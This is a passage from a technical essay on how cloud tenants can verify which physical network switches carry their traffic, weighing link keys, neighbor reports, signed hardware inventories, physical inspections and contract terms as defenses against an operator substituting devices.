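Link keys come closest to solving the relay problem. MACsec, a standard for encrypting traffic on a single Ethernet cable, has the devices at both ends agree on a key. Suppose the tenant's network card does this with leaf 12, and the leaf has to sign the exchange with its TPM's identity key. The tenant would then accept a quote for leaf 12 only if it came from a TPM with the same serial number as the one that signed. An altered leaf 12 could forward the exchange to a spare switch, but the spare, running genuine firmware, wouldn't release the resulting key, so leaf 12 couldn't read the traffic. A device added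 to the cable wouldn't have the key either.

The tenant's cards can check only the leaves, so for the 1,024 cables between leaves and spines, each leaf would have to check its own spines and sign a statement of their identities. The tenant could trust that statement because it had already attested the leaf. Fedorkow et al. and Birkholz et al. both outline exchanges of evidence between neighboring devices, but neither ties the quote to the link's key. MACsec also doesn't help on InfiniBand, and an operator that controls the tenant's network card may also control its keys.

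Neighbor reports need less new equipment. Many network devices use the Link Layer Discovery Protocol (LLDP) to identify themselves to the device at the other end of a cable. If a tenant has four servers, four of its attested cards connect to each of its eight leaves, and each card could report the serial number it received from that leaf. The reports would reveal a mistake in the operator's list, but they wouldn't stop a deliberate attack, because ordinary LLDP announcements are unsigned and an altered leaf could send the spare's serial number. The reports are strong evidence only when combined with link keys.

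### Signed inventories

Some cloud providers and chip makers already have inventories for servers. Google's *TDX CVM attestation and provenance* explains how a customer can take the processor's identifier from a confidential virtual machine's evidence and look it up in a public registry. The entry shows the host's location and when Google last provisioned its attestation certificates. Google also puts a hash of the project, zone and instance number in the signed evidence, so evidence from another customer's machine doesn't pass. In Google's example, the location is a region, "us-central1". A similar entry for a switch wouldn't distinguish spine 9 from a switch in the storeroom.

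*A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) defines a signed statement that a particular Intel platform belongs to a named owner. The owner or someone acting for it signs the statement, not Intel, and the statement is only as trustworthy as that signer. Flashbots, a blockchain research company whose staff helped write *Proof of Cloud*, has added Google's check to its verification software because the check is available now, but it would prefer Intel's approach, which any hosting company can adopt.

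Inventories go out of date. Statements from Intel's tool are valid for five years by default, and the draft advises shorter periods but has no built-in way to revoke a statement early. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach (2026) point out in *Mind the Gap* that a dishonest operator could take an endorsed machine out of the building and keep using its endorsement. Under the five-year default, a machine removed after two months could still pass as being in the building for another 58 months.

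Apple, as a customer of Google, has a more ambitious arrangement. Apple explains in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* that its private AI service, which previously ran only in its own data centers, now also uses Google Cloud servers. To guard against supply-chain tampering, Apple keeps an append-only ledger of all the Google hardware in the service. For components that could leak user data if compromised, the evidence must rest on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026) add in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* that the two companies built open-source host software so that outsiders can inspect it. Neither company says whether the ledger includes network switches.

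A ledger like this would suit the 48 switches if each entry gave the switch's position as well as its serial number. Because nobody can remove an old entry unnoticed, the operator couldn't list switch 2009 as spine 9 for one tenant and switch 1009 as spine 9 for the next without both entries staying visible. The operator could still give every tenant the same false entry, so someone has to compare the ledger with the equipment.

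### Inspections and contracts

An inspector can make that comparison. A switch's serial number is often printed on its label, but a dishonest operator could swap labels. A better test is to disconnect the switch from every network, plug a laptop into its management port and send a nonce. The isolated switch can't get its answer from a device in the storeroom. At ten minutes per switch, testing all 48 would take eight hours. The best time to test is before the cluster opens, because disconnecting a leaf switch cuts off 32 GPUs.

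The inspector should also trace the cables and seal the switches, since the operator could otherwise replace a switch after the inspection. Apple takes similar precautions with the servers in its own data centers. According to its 2024 announcement, quoted in Arcium's *Beyond Apple's Promises*, Apple photographs the components in high resolution, seals each server and activates a tamper switch. An outside observer monitors further checks at the data center. Apple has also commissioned an independent examination of its controls over the system that provisions these servers.

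Smaller providers have begun to inspect one another's machines. iExec's *Proof of Cloud* describes an alliance (separate from the paper of the same name) whose members hold physical inspection ceremonies. zkVerify (2025), another member, reports that one ceremony included random challenges and live checks of the processors' evidence. The results go into a shared registry. The alliance expected to add its sixth machine within weeks, so it was working on a much smaller scale than a 48-switch cluster.

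Contract terms are the only one of the five remedies that addresses refusal. A tenant could ask for:

- a signed list with the position and serial number of every switch
- notice before the operator replaces or restarts one
- a deadline for answers, with a refund or a right to leave if the operator keeps missing it
- a promise not to copy the tenant's traffic
- the right to send an inspector without warning

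Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach consider existing ways of identifying a cloud's servers sufficient when the customer has a contract with the provider, because the customer can sue. For switches, the signed answers would make such a contract easier to enforce. If an inspector later found number 2009 in a storeroom, the tenant would have a list, signed by the operator, that placed it at spine 9, along with months of quotes from the wrong device. But damages wouldn't recover stolen weights, and if an intruder had changed the list, the operator might not know it was in breach.
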